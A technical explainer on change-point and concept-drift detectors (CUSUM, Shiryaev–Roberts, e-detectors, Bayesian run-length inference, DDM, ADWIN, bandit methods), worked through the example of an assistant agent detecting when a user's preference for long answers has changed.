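In the running example Λ is 12 for an objection and 0.42 for an acceptance. The 1 in the formula adds a new possible starting point at each interaction. During a long series of acceptances R settles at about 0.73. Two objections then raise it to 20.7 and 261, which triggers an alarm at a threshold of 200, while CUSUM with a threshold of ln 200 needs a third objection. A fair comparison would set the two thresholds to give the same average run length, so this example doesn't show that Shiryaev–Roberts is faster in general. When nothing has changed, R(n) grows on average by exactly 1 per interaction, so the average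 run length can't be below the threshold.

Polunchenko and colleagues describe the setting in which the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is exactly optimal. The change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms, and the detector restarts after each one. Shiryaev–Roberts then has the shortest mean delay of all rules with the same average run length, again for independent data with known distributions.

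That setting suits an agent that watches a very stable preference with a low threshold, but it suits the running example less well. With the hazard rate of one in 660 estimated from the HorizonBench survey, and an average run length of 1,470, the real change would come before the first false alarm about 70% of the time. Neither rule uses the hazard rate. Shiryaev–Roberts is the limit of a Bayesian method as the assumed chance of a change at each interaction shrinks towards zero.

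### When the new rate is unknown

A developer can rarely know in advance that the user's objection rate will rise to 60%, and a detector built for that rate is slow to notice smaller changes. The mean delay is 5.4 interactions if the rate rises to 60%, about 16 if it rises to 30%, and about 38 if it rises to 20%. If the new rate is below about 26%, the average score is negative even after the change, so the alarm goes off only after a chance cluster of objections.

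One remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio. For every possible starting point, the agent estimates the new rate from the responses since then and uses that estimate to score them. It raises an alarm if the highest total is large enough. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, as false alarms become very rare, this method detects changes asymptotically as fast as a rule that is given the new rate.

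The estimate is unreliable when it rests on only a few responses. After two objections in a row, the best-fitting new rate is 100%, and each objection scores ln(1/0.05) = 3.00. The total of 5.99 is above the threshold of 5.30, so any two consecutive objections would raise an alarm. A contented user produces such a pair about once in every 420 long answers. The threshold would have to be higher to match ordinary CUSUM's average run length.

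To avoid committing to one estimate of the new rate, the developer can use a mixture, which takes a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for several possible rates, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With four equal weights, detecting a rise to 60% takes at most ln 4 = 1.39 more evidence than with a detector built only for 60%, or about 1.2 more interactions. But the mixture detects a rise to 20% much sooner than that detector would.

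In their standard forms, both methods must revisit the whole history at each step, because neither has a one-line formula like Page's. Developers often search only a recent window. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, object that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. They also note that the usual guarantees for the generalised likelihood ratio are approximations that hold only as false alarms become extremely rare, and that most such methods assume a particular family of distributions.

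Their alternative, the e-detector, starts from the guarantee. An e-detector is any quantity M(n), never negative, that satisfies

E[M(τ)] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for when to stop and every distribution the data could have before a change. If the agent raises an alarm when M reaches 200, then M is at least 200 at that moment, so the expected time of a false alarm is at least 200 too. Shin and colleagues build e-detectors from bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A new bet starts at each interaction, and no bet can be expected to make money while the claim is true. Adding the bets up gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts, and keeping the largest gives a version of CUSUM.

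The running example shows what this adds. For each response, let x be 1 for an objection and 0 for an acceptance, and multiply the money in the bet by

1 + 11.58 × (x − 0.05)

This comes to 12 for an objection and 0.42 for an acceptance, the same likelihood ratios as before. Its average can't exceed 1 if the chance of an objection, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 5%. The guarantee of 200 therefore needs neither independent responses nor a constant objection rate. x can also be any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of a draft that the user deleted. But the guarantee still fails if a user objects to 30% of long answers on a bad afternoon. To restore it, the agent would have to use the highest objection rate that a contented user ever reaches instead of 5%, which would make real changes slower to detect.

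The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an agent can run one Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each of four possible new rates and average the results. It then stores four numbers instead of the whole history. Shin and colleagues let the number of candidate rates grow slowly over time.

They tried the approach on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before any improvement. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

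*E-detectors* bounds the detection delay only for certain kinds of data, while its guarantee against false alarms covers many more situations. The method also requires a known limit on the rate before the change. If the agent has no such limit because the user is new, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes an alternative based on backward confidence sequences, which can detect a change in an average from any value to any other.

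### When a false alarm must be unlikely at any given time

Average run length is a mean, so very different rules can have the same value. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first interaction half the time, and otherwise at the 399th, has an average run length of 200, but half of its users would lose a correct note immediately. Ramdas (2026) makes this objection in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* and credits Yajun Mei with an earlier version.

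By contrast, CUSUM spreads the risk of a false alarm roughly evenly over time when responses are independent. Polunchenko and colleagues explain that for the most popular detectors, the time to a false alarm is then approximately exponential, so the mean describes the risk well. In the running example, the chance of a false alarm is between 6% and 7% over the first 100 long answers and about half over the first 1,000. When responses depend on one another, the mean may no longer describe the risk. For that case, Polunchenko and colleagues suggest limiting the chance of a false alarm within any window of a fixed length, given that none occurred before it.

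E-detectors give some protection against false alarms even without independence. Ramdas shows that if the alarm threshold is b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t interactions is at most t/b. If the agent decides along the way when to stop watching, the same limit holds with t replaced by the expected number of interactions. Ramdas also allows t to count only the occasions when data arrive. For this agent, those are the long answers, so weeks of short answers would not raise the limit. At a threshold of 200 the protection is weak, since the limit reaches 50% after 100 long answers, but the limit still excludes rules that raise half their false alarms at the start.

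Some applications need a firmer limit on false alarms. If a false alarm would delete a preference about confirming payments, for example, a developer may want the chance of any false alarm to stay below 5% over a whole year. Baron and Malov calculate CUSUM thresholds that limit this chance over a fixed number of interactions. A crude version of their argument sets the threshold at ln((n + 1)/α), where n is the number of interactions and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For 1,000 long answers and a 5% chance, the threshold is 9.9. This raises the mean delay in the running example from 5.4 interactions to about nine, and lowers the chance of a false alarm during the 1,000 answers from about half to below 5%. Baron and Malov's own bounds are tighter, so they allow a somewhat lower threshold. An agent that tracks many preferences at once would need a stricter limit for each.

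An agent can also limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it watches. The method in *A note on online change point detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2023) does this even when the averages before and after the change are unknown. At each step, it compares the averages on either side of every possible change point, and its threshold rises slowly over time to make up for the growing number of comparisons.

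With high probability, the delay is then at most proportional to

(σ²/κ²) × ln(Δ/α)

where σ measures the noise, κ is the size of the change, Δ is the number of observations before it, and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. A user who changes after a long stable period is therefore slightly harder to detect. With α at 5%, this bound is about 30% higher for a change after 1,000 observations than for one after 100.

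The method assumes independent observations and needs enough of them before the change to establish what was normal. It has to recheck the history at every step. Yu and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds in practice by simulation, using data from before any change. A newer paper, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), constructs detectors with guarantees on either the average run length or the chance of a false alarm, without assuming a particular family of distributions.

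## Tracking the time since the last change with Bayesian detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, and Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, independently developed a Bayesian method that keeps a probability for every possible time of the last change. Unlike CUSUM, it gives the probability that the user has changed and predicts how the user will respond to the next long answer.

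The run length is the number of responses since the last change. If a user has received 43 long answers, the current run might cover all 43, only the last three, or only the latest one.

### How a run grows or resets

When a response arrives, either the current run continues and grows by one, or a change has just happened and a new run starts with this response. The agent gives each run length r a weight w(r) and updates the weights with two formulas:

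new w(r + 1) = w(r) × (1 − H) × π(r)

new w(1) = (sum of all the old weights) × H × π(0)

H is the hazard rate, and π(r) is the predictive probability of the new response given only the r responses already in the run. A new run has no responses yet, so π(0) comes from the agent's prior beliefs about what users want after a change. Dividing each new weight by the sum of all the new weights gives the probability of each run length.

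The agent forecasts the next response by averaging the predictions of all the runs, weighted by each run's probability, so it doesn't have to decide which run is right. The forecast also allows for the chance H that another change comes before that response.

H can also vary with the length of the run. Adams and MacKay define the hazard function as the probability that a run ends at a given length if it has lasted that long. With a constant H, the agent treats a preference the user has held for two years as just as likely to change tomorrow as one formed last week.

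The formulas above follow Fearnhead and Liu, who place a possible change before the new response. Adams and MacKay place it after the response, so the newest run in their version is always empty. With a constant hazard rate H, that empty run has probability exactly H after every response, whatever the user does. An alarm set to trigger when a run length of zero becomes probable will therefore never go off, so developers should instead add up the probabilities of all the short runs.

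### Three objections in a row

For responses that are either objections or acceptances, the usual choice is a Beta-Bernoulli model. The agent starts each run with a uniform prior, which treats every objection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k objections in r responses, its beliefs about the rate follow a Beta distribution, and the predictive probability of another objection is

(k + 1)/(r + 2)

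Suppose the user has received 40 long answers and objected to two, and the agent treats these as a single run. The probability that the user objects to the next long answer is then 3/42, or about 7%, if nothing has changed, and 1/2 if a new run has just begun. The user now objects three times in a row. The table shows every weight after the first two of these objections, for two hazard rates.

| Objection | Possible history | Weight if H = 0.01 | Weight if H = 0.001 |
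|---|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 0.99 × 3/42 = 0.0707 | 0.999 × 3/42 = 0.0714 |
| First | Change before the first objection | 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.0050 | 0.001 × 1/2 = 0.0005 |
| Second | No change | 0.0707 × 0.99 × 4/43 = 0.00651 | 0.0714 × 0.999 × 4/43 = 0.00663 |
| Second | Change before the first objection | 0.0050 × 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.00330 | 0.0005 × 0.999 × 2/3 = 0.00033 |
| Second | Change before the second objection | 0.0757 × 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.00038 | 0.0719 × 0.001 × 1/2 = 0.00004 |

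The 0.0757 and 0.0719 in the last row are the sums of the two weights after the first objection. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the probability of a change after the first objection is 0.0050/0.0757, or 7%. After the second it is (0.00330 + 0.00038)/0.01019, or 36%. Continuing in the same way gives these probabilities that the preference has changed since the first 40 answers:

| Objections in a row | H = 0.01 | H = 0.001 |
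|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 27% |
| 4 | 96% | 69% |

After three objections, two agents with the same log would disagree about whether a change was likely, only because their developers assumed different hazard rates. A hazard rate ten times lower makes the odds of a change about ten times lower. In this example, the fourth objection multiplies the odds by about six, so a tenfold error in the hazard rate shifts the odds about as much as one or two objections. That error makes little difference over a long series of objections, but an agent usually has to decide after only a few.

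The rough hazard rates estimated earlier were one in 660 from the HorizonBench survey and one in 110 from book ratings. After three objections, they would give a 36% and a 77% probability, respectively, that the preference has changed. Neither rate is precise enough to determine whether three objections indicate a change.

*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes the hazard rate as a setting for adjusting the detector's sensitivity, and developers may use it that way rather than as an estimate. That is reasonable if the developer only wants a useful number of alarms, but an agent tuned this way shouldn't tell anyone that there is a 79% chance that the user has changed.

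The prior on the new objection rate also matters. With the known rates of the CUSUM example, three objections were 1,728 times as probable after a change as without one. With the uniform prior and rates learned from the log, they are only about 331 times as probable. The agent needs more evidence because it has to allow for every possible new rate, including rates below 5%.

The forecast is less sensitive to the hazard rate than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the preference has changed. After three objections, the predicted chance that the user will object to the next long answer is 13% under the old run alone and 80% under a run that began with the first objection. Averaging over all the runs gives 65% with a hazard rate of 0.01 and 31% with a rate of 0.001. An agent could use this forecast to choose the length of its next answer without first deciding whether the preference has changed.

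If the user accepts the next three long answers, the probability falls from 79% to 48%, then 28%, then 18%. A short burst of objections therefore need not have a lasting effect. However, the method has no separate category for one-off exceptions, and outlier-resistant versions handle them better.

A longer exception causes more trouble. Adams and MacKay assume that the rates before and after a change are unrelated. If a user objects to ten long answers during a busy week and then accepts them again, the model may detect two changes. It would then start learning the objection rate from scratch, even though the user has returned to an old preference.

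### The cost of remembering every run

Each response adds another possible run length, so the computation per response grows in proportion to the length of the log. This hardly matters for a single preference, because each run needs only a weight and two counts, but it could for a service that tracks hundreds of preferences for each of millions of users.

Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths in the tail of the distribution when their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per response then stays roughly constant, at a level that depends on the expected run length.

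Fearnhead and Liu's more careful method keeps every run length whose weight is above a cutoff, plus a random selection of the others. It raises the weights of the randomly selected ones so that discarding the rest doesn't bias the result on average. When they used it to divide human DNA into regions of different composition, it kept an average of 117 possible run lengths, while the exact method would have needed over 3,500.

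Pruning can permanently remove a run that later responses would have supported. Fearnhead and Liu argue that a run with a similar starting point should remain, so the estimated change point will be only slightly wrong. The cutoff should still be well below the hazard rate, H. If H is one in 10,000 and the user accepts a long answer, a new run starts with a probability of about 0.00005, and a cutoff of 0.0001 applied to every run would delete it immediately.

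A newer algorithm, *Bagel* (2026), reduces computation by merging the beliefs attached to different runs. In records of language-model use at Microsoft's Azure cloud service, it detected changes that matched visible shifts in the level and daily pattern of use. Nobody had labelled the true changes, so the test couldn't measure accuracy.

### Shiryaev's rule and the comparison with CUSUM

To turn probabilities into an alarm, the agent needs a stopping rule. Albert Shiryaev worked one out in the 1960s for a simpler problem, in which there is a single change, the rates before and after it are known, and the hazard rate is constant. Let p be the probability that the change has already happened. Before each response, the agent allows for a new change:

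q = p + (1 − p) × H

It then updates on the response, using the same likelihood ratio Λ as before (12 for an objection and 0.42 for an acceptance):

new p = qΛ/(qΛ + 1 − q)

The agent raises an alarm when p reaches 1 − α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The probability that nothing has changed is then at most α, so at most a fraction α of all alarms can be false. Veeravalli and Banerjee present Shiryaev's proof that this rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same limit on false alarms. The proof requires the probability of a false alarm to equal α exactly, which Polunchenko and colleagues note is rarely possible.

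In the running example, p starts at 0. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the first, second and third objections raise it to 11%, 61% and 95%. With a hazard rate of 0.001, they raise it to 1%, 14% and 65%. These figures are higher than in the Beta-Bernoulli example because the agent now knows both objection rates.

Shiryaev's rule also shows where CUSUM hides its assumption about how often users change. Veeravalli and Banerjee rewrite the rule using R, which is the odds of a change divided by H. The alarm goes off when

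R ≥ (1 − α)/(αH)

When the hazard rate H is small, R is close to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so making H ten times lower works much like making the threshold ten times higher. On CUSUM's logarithmic scale, this raises the threshold by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which takes about two more interactions to reach. A developer who uses CUSUM and thinks changes are rare can therefore raise its threshold.

The hazard rate has little effect on how fast evidence builds up after that. For very small α, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the average delay as approximately

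|ln α|/(D + |ln(1 − H)|)

where D is CUSUM's average score after a change (1.14 in the running example). The second term is only 0.01 when H is 0.01. If the responses contained almost no information, the second term would dominate, and the best rule would be close to a timer that declares a change after a fixed number of interactions.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's rule in a simulation, with thresholds set to give each an average run length of 1,000. They then shifted the average of noisy data by half a standard deviation. CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, when the change came at the very start, but the other rules were faster when it came later. Most changes in an established user's preferences will come later, which slightly favours the Bayesian approach.

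The Bayesian method's main advantage is that it outputs a probability, which the agent can weigh against how harmful each mistake would be. But the developer has to supply a hazard rate and a prior for the new objection rate, and the probability is only as reliable as those inputs. Shiryaev's limit on false alarms averages over the assumed times of change, so if real changes are ten times rarer than the agent assumes, a larger share of its alarms will be false. CUSUM's guaranteed average run length doesn't depend on how often users change.

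Some agents use a simpler method, counting how often a stored memory leads to success or failure and discarding it when the score drops too low. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that such a counter, if it can't go above a fixed maximum, is a CUSUM test, so it too has a built-in assumption about the new failure rate. When success and failure count equally, the assumption is that a memory that used to work 95% of the time will work only 5% of the time once it is out of date. In the long-answer example, that would mean a user who goes from objecting to 5% of long answers to objecting to 95%. A counter without a maximum is worse, because a long record of success can keep an outdated memory in use indefinitely.

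Another simple approach is to let old evidence fade at a fixed rate. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) tests whether language models do this when they read a sequence of observations that changes halfway through. If each new response reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the agent's whole record never carries more weight than about 20 new responses. The agent will adapt to a change, but it also keeps losing useful evidence about a user whose preferences are stable. Run-length inference can use all 43 responses while a change seems unlikely and quickly shift to the last three when one seems likely.

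The original run-length method had no guarantee against false alarms. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) notes that earlier work on the method seldom analysed false alarms or detection delay. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) gave bounds on both for a modified version, which raises an alarm and restarts when a later starting point has more weight than the current one.

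In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) extended this to responses with more than two categories, so an agent could also count requests for more detail. Instead of using a fixed hazard rate, their version gives possible changes a weight of about 1/n, where n is the number of responses since the last restart. But they assume that changes don't depend on the algorithm's earlier actions, which rules out users whose preferences the agent has influenced. They also say their method is biased towards detecting large changes.

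### When the agent chooses what it observes

An agent that chooses between long and short answers learns about long ones only when it writes them. Its problem is therefore a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options (called arms) and sees only the result of its choice.

Thompson sampling is a common way to make these choices. For each option, the agent draws a success rate at random from its current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. An option it knows little about can get a high draw, so the agent still tries it now and then.

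*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Mellor and Shapiro, 2013) combines Thompson sampling with run lengths. The learner first draws a run length according to its probability, then draws the success rates using only the results from that run. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.01, an agent that has just seen three objections would act as though nothing had changed about one time in five. Mellor and Shapiro see this as an advantage, because a method that never commits to a single verdict avoids some of the difficulty of handling false alarms.

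They tried two models of change. In the global model, all options change at once, so every result helps estimate a single run length. In the per-arm model, each option changes independently and has its own run length. The global model seems a better fit for the choice between long and short answers, since a user who stops liking one will often come to prefer the other. It would be a poor fit for an agent's whole memory, because a change in preferred length would also make the agent forget how the user likes citations.

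In the per-arm model, when the agent stops using an option, it gets no new results for it, so only the hazard rate affects that option's run length. If H is 0.01 and the agent writes only short answers for 50 interactions, the probability it assigns to a change in the user's response to long answers rises to about 40%. If H is 0.001, it rises only to about 5%. In the first case, if the user accepts 95% of short answers, Thompson sampling would try a long answer roughly once in 50 interactions. The assumed hazard rate therefore also determines how often the agent rechecks old decisions.

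Mellor and Shapiro tested their learners over a million steps, with a true hazard rate of one in 10,000. When all the options changed together, the global version made about 5,900 mistakes and the per-arm version about 12,100. UCB, a standard method for options that don't change, made about 178,300. A global version that learned the hazard rate from the data did almost as well as the one that was given it, making about 6,700 mistakes.

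Learning a separate hazard rate for each option worked much less well. When the options changed independently, the per-arm version made about 13,000 mistakes when it was given the hazard rate and 30,800 when it had to learn one for each option. An agent learning a hazard rate for every preference of every user would have far less data, so it would probably do better to pool data across users.

The method also did less well on problems that didn't match its assumptions. In a competition whose success rates mostly rose and fell in regular cycles, the global version made nearly twice as many mistakes as the best rival. A user's preference for short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends may resemble those cycles more than a single lasting change. On clicks from Yahoo's front page, the method's best version had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.53 for UCB, a much smaller advantage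 than in the simulations.

Bandit learners can detect changes without using run lengths. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) combines a bandit learner with a generalised likelihood ratio test that needs no hazard rate.

Some actions provide much more evidence of a preference change than others, whichever detector the agent uses. Suppose that short answers prompt a request for more detail 10% of the time if the user has gone back to liking long ones, and 2% of the time if the user still likes short ones. Each short answer after the change would then provide an average of 0.084 nats of evidence for it. A long answer in the running example provides 1.14 nats, about 14 times as much. After switching to short answers, the agent could therefore need many times more interactions to discover that it was wrong than it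 needed to make the switch.

Halme and Koivunen review a similar problem in which a system can watch only a few of its sensors at once. One solution follows a single sensor until its CUSUM total returns to zero or triggers an alarm, then moves to the next. Another adds a small amount to the score of every unwatched sensor at each step, so the system eventually checks them all. An agent could use the second idea to schedule an occasional long answer. But Halme and Koivunen point out that a bandit learner tries to collect as much reward as possible, while a detector tries to find changes quickly. A long answer that would reveal a change may also be one that the user doesn't want.

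## Drift detectors that need no model of the user

Concept-drift detectors need no assumption about how the user will respond after a change, whereas CUSUM and Bayesian detectors need either a new objection rate or a prior over possible rates. Researchers built drift detectors for machine-learning models that make predictions on a continuous stream of data. "Concept drift" means that the pattern a model has learned no longer holds. Most of these detectors track the model's errors and raise an alarm when errors become more frequent. An agent can use them by counting each objection to a long answer as an error.

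### New questions or new preferences

Objections can become more frequent even if the user's preferences stay the same. Suppose a user objects to 2% of long answers to technical questions and 40% of long answers to quick ones, such as what time a shop opens. If 8% of the user's questions are quick, the overall objection rate is about 5%. If a new project raises that share to half, the rate rises to 21%.

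In the drift literature, virtual drift is a change in the inputs alone, and real drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. For this agent, the input is the user's request and the output is the user's response to a long answer, so only real drift is a change in preference.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested detectors on artificial streams of both kinds. Detectors that monitor errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Retraining a model after such an alarm used 2,000 labelled examples and improved its accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every real change.

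Oda's own monitor measures both kinds of drift and identified the right one in every test, but it needed 500 to 1,650 examples. It can also report that the old and new inputs are too different to compare. If a user who has only asked about cooking starts asking only about tax law, we can't tell from the log whether their preferred answer length has also changed.

For a single user, a simpler remedy is to count objections separately for each kind of request, but each count then contains even fewer responses.

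### DDM and Page-Hinkley

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i long answers, let p be the share the user has objected to. The standard deviation of that estimate is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It then uses two levels:

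- warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose a user has objected to two of the first 40 long answers, and p + s is at its lowest at that point. The warning level is then 0.119 and the drift level 0.153. If the user objects to the next three long answers, p + s rises to 0.114, 0.141 and 0.165. The second of these objections triggers a warning and the third an alarm.

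After an alarm, DDM learns a new model from the examples since the warning, which in this case are only two objections. If p + s falls after a warning without reaching the drift level, Gama and colleagues treat the warning as a false alarm and keep the old model. This would prevent some short bursts of objections from replacing a correct note.

DDM detects changes more slowly as the log grows, because it computes the error rate p over everything since the last alarm. After 400 long answers and 20 objections, the user would have to object nine times in a row to trigger an alarm.

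The method also has trouble with users who rarely object. It relies on a normal approximation that needs more than 30 examples, so an agent might wait for 30 responses before recording the minimum. But about 21% of users with a 5% objection rate will accept all of the first 30 long answers. For them, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the first objection triggers an alarm.

Gerencsér, Prosdocimi and Vágó, in *Change detection for finite dimensional Gaussian linear systems*, use "Page-Hinkley detector" as another name for CUSUM. The version used on data streams usually replaces the likelihood score with

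x − (average of x so far) − tolerance

where x is 1 for an objection and 0 for an acceptance. The tolerance stops small fluctuations from adding up.

The developer doesn't have to specify the new objection rate in this version, but the settings still imply one. If the average is fixed at 5%, a tolerance of 0.21 and an alarm threshold of 1.58 make this version identical to the CUSUM detector built for a rise from 5% to 60%.

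Settings meant for long data streams can be useless for a single user. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tried Page-Hinkley thresholds from 30 to 2,000. In the running example, reaching even a threshold of 30 would take about 120 long answers after the change, because the average keeps rising and each new objection exceeds it by less.

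### ADWIN and the price of assuming less

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent responses and changes its length as the data change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare developers from guessing how fast changes happen. The basic method tries every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ responses and a newer part with n₁. If the average objection rates of the two parts differ by at least ε, it drops the older part. The required difference is

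ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁)

where n is the total number of responses and δ is a confidence parameter. As long as the average hasn't changed within the window, the chance of a false cut at any given interaction is at most δ.

In the running example, let n₀ be 40 and δ be 0.05, and suppose the observed rates are exactly 5% before the change and 60% after it, a difference of 0.55. After 21 later responses, ε is 0.555, just above that difference. After 22, it falls to 0.548 and ADWIN cuts the window. CUSUM, which is given both rates, needs about five later responses.

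Some of this gap comes from not knowing when the change happened. ADWIN has to test every possible cut, so the formula divides δ by n to keep the combined chance of a false cut below δ. If the agent tested only one cut, chosen in advance, nine later responses would be enough.

The formula also allows for any responses between 0 and 1, however much they vary. A contented user's responses vary much less than this worst case, because 95% of them are the same. ADWIN is therefore far more cautious than δ suggests. After two objections in 40 long answers, it would make a cut only after six more in a row. A contented user whose responses are independent would object to every answer in a particular run of six about once in 64 million times. CUSUM would also be slower if it were this strict. With a guaranteed average run length of a million, it would take about 13 interactions.

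The length of the earlier record matters as well:

| Long answers before the change | Long answers needed after it |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 22 |
| 100 | 18 |
| 400 | 18 |

ADWIN can never confirm the change with only ten earlier responses, because the old objection rate is too uncertain. Beyond about 100 earlier responses, a longer record doesn't help, because the number of possible cuts grows too.

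Bifet and Gavaldà also give a formula that uses the observed variance instead of the worst case. It suits long streams, but it includes a correction for small samples. With 40 earlier responses and the same δ, it would need nearly 240 later ones.

### Comparing two averages in an agent's memory

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, apply a similar idea directly to an agent's memory. Their method, PAMU, tracks five features of a conversation: tone, answer length, emotion, information density and formality. For each one it keeps two averages. The sliding-window average gives equal weight to the last W turns and ignores everything earlier. The exponential average includes every turn but gives older ones less weight:

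new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest value

PAMU combines the two averages into an instruction for the model, such as "Length: brief". It also divides the difference between the averages by a measure of their variability. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can rewrite the instruction or reorganise the memory.

A gap between the averages, like a CUSUM alarm, suggests a recent change but doesn't show that the change will last. Suppose an agent applied the method to a user's objections, with a window of five and β = 0.95, and both averages stood at 5%. Three objections in a row would raise the window average to as much as 60%, but the exponential average to only about 19%.

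PAMU's measure of length has a more basic problem. It averages the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the agent's own recent answers. If the agent keeps writing long answers to someone who dislikes them, PAMU will record a preference for long answers.

Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. They scored the answers by how closely their wording matched reference answers. On questions about time, PAMU raised one system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 17.55 to 23.23. Most of the F1 gains on other questions were small, and one score fell. These results show that PAMU can help a model answer questions about a conversation, but the tests did not measure whether it recognises a changed preference.

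The only direct test of a preference change was a scripted five-turn conversation. The user asks for something short and funny, then mentions a serious task and asks for more detail. Human judges rated how well the response matched the user's wishes at 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. The new style was right for that task, but the user never said they had stopped liking jokes. The experiment didn't test what the agent would do after the task, how often PAMU would raise an alarm for a user who hadn't changed, or how it would handle a slip. The paper doesn't give the alarm threshold or the window length, so a developer can't work out the false-alarm rate from it.

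### Detecting changes while choosing between options

A bandit learner can use a drift detector to decide when to start over. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) combines UCB with a CUSUM or Page-Hinkley detector. UCB favours options that have done well or that it has tried too rarely to judge. When the detector raises an alarm, the learner restarts UCB's estimates.

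Besson and colleagues explain that UCB tries inferior options too rarely to detect when one improves, so these methods usually force the learner to try every option regularly. The number of forced trials is typically proportional to √(A × C × T), where A is the number of options, C the number of changes and T the number of interactions. Ignoring the constant, an agent choosing between long and short answers would need about 45 forced trials for one change in 1,000 interactions. If all the options change together, the learner can skip the forced trials.

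Many changes in preference do not affect what the agent should do. For example, a user may change how they rank two rarely used formats, or prefer short answers for an hour. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) ask whether a learner can ignore such changes and respond only to those that matter. In a dueling bandit, the user sees two options at a time and says which they prefer.

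Their definition of a significant shift, which they take from earlier work by Buening and Saha, depends on the accumulated cost of staying with an option. At each step, that cost is the probability that the user would prefer the best option to it, minus one half. An option has significant regret if, over some period of n steps,

total cost ≥ √(K × n)

where K is the number of options. A significant shift has happened once every option has had such a period since the last shift, so that no option has been safe to use throughout.

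Suppose an agent can give long or short answers, and long ones were clearly better until the change. If the user now prefers short answers in 60% of comparisons, staying with long ones adds 0.1 regret per step, and the regret becomes significant after about 200 steps. If the user prefers short answers 95% of the time, it becomes significant after about ten steps. A strong preference that lasts for three answers would never count as significant, which is reasonable for many exceptions.

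Suk and Agarwal want a learner whose total regret grows in proportion to √(K × L × T) without being told L, the number of significant shifts. They prove that this is impossible if we assume only that one option beats every other at each moment. Their counterexample has three options and switches at random between two opposite rankings. The middle option is nearly tied with the other two in both rankings, so it is always safe. But every comparison looks like the toss of a fair coin, so the learner can't tell which option is safe. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time even though no significant shift occurs.

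The goal becomes achievable, up to logarithmic factors, if preferences satisfy two conditions at every moment. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a user prefers short to medium and medium to long, their preference for short over long is at least as strong as either of the other two. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that their preference for short over long is no stronger than the other two added together.

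Both conditions always hold when there are only two options. With three answer lengths, a real user might violate the triangle inequality by barely noticing the difference between neighbouring lengths but strongly preferring short answers to long ones. The counterexample also requires preferences that keep reversing at random, which seems unlikely for answer length.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is of little use for a single user because it includes a factor of log³(T), which is about 330 for 1,000 comparisons. Unless the unspecified constant in front is very small, the bound is higher than the loss from getting every comparison wrong.

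### How often the detectors are wrong

Recent tests differ on which detectors raise the most false alarms. Oda ran each detector on 40 artificial streams. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing changes, then inserted one change at a random point in each run. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, also measured how the choice of prediction model affects a detector that monitors the model's errors.

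| Detector | Oda: runs with a false alarm | Cerqueira and colleagues: correct alarms for gradual changes | Iovine and colleagues: mean examples between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 3–10% | 4,365–9,728 |
| CUSUM | Not tested | 2–13% | 28,891–91,195 |
| DDM | 65% | 4–8% | 1,408–238,456 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 1–12% | Not reported |

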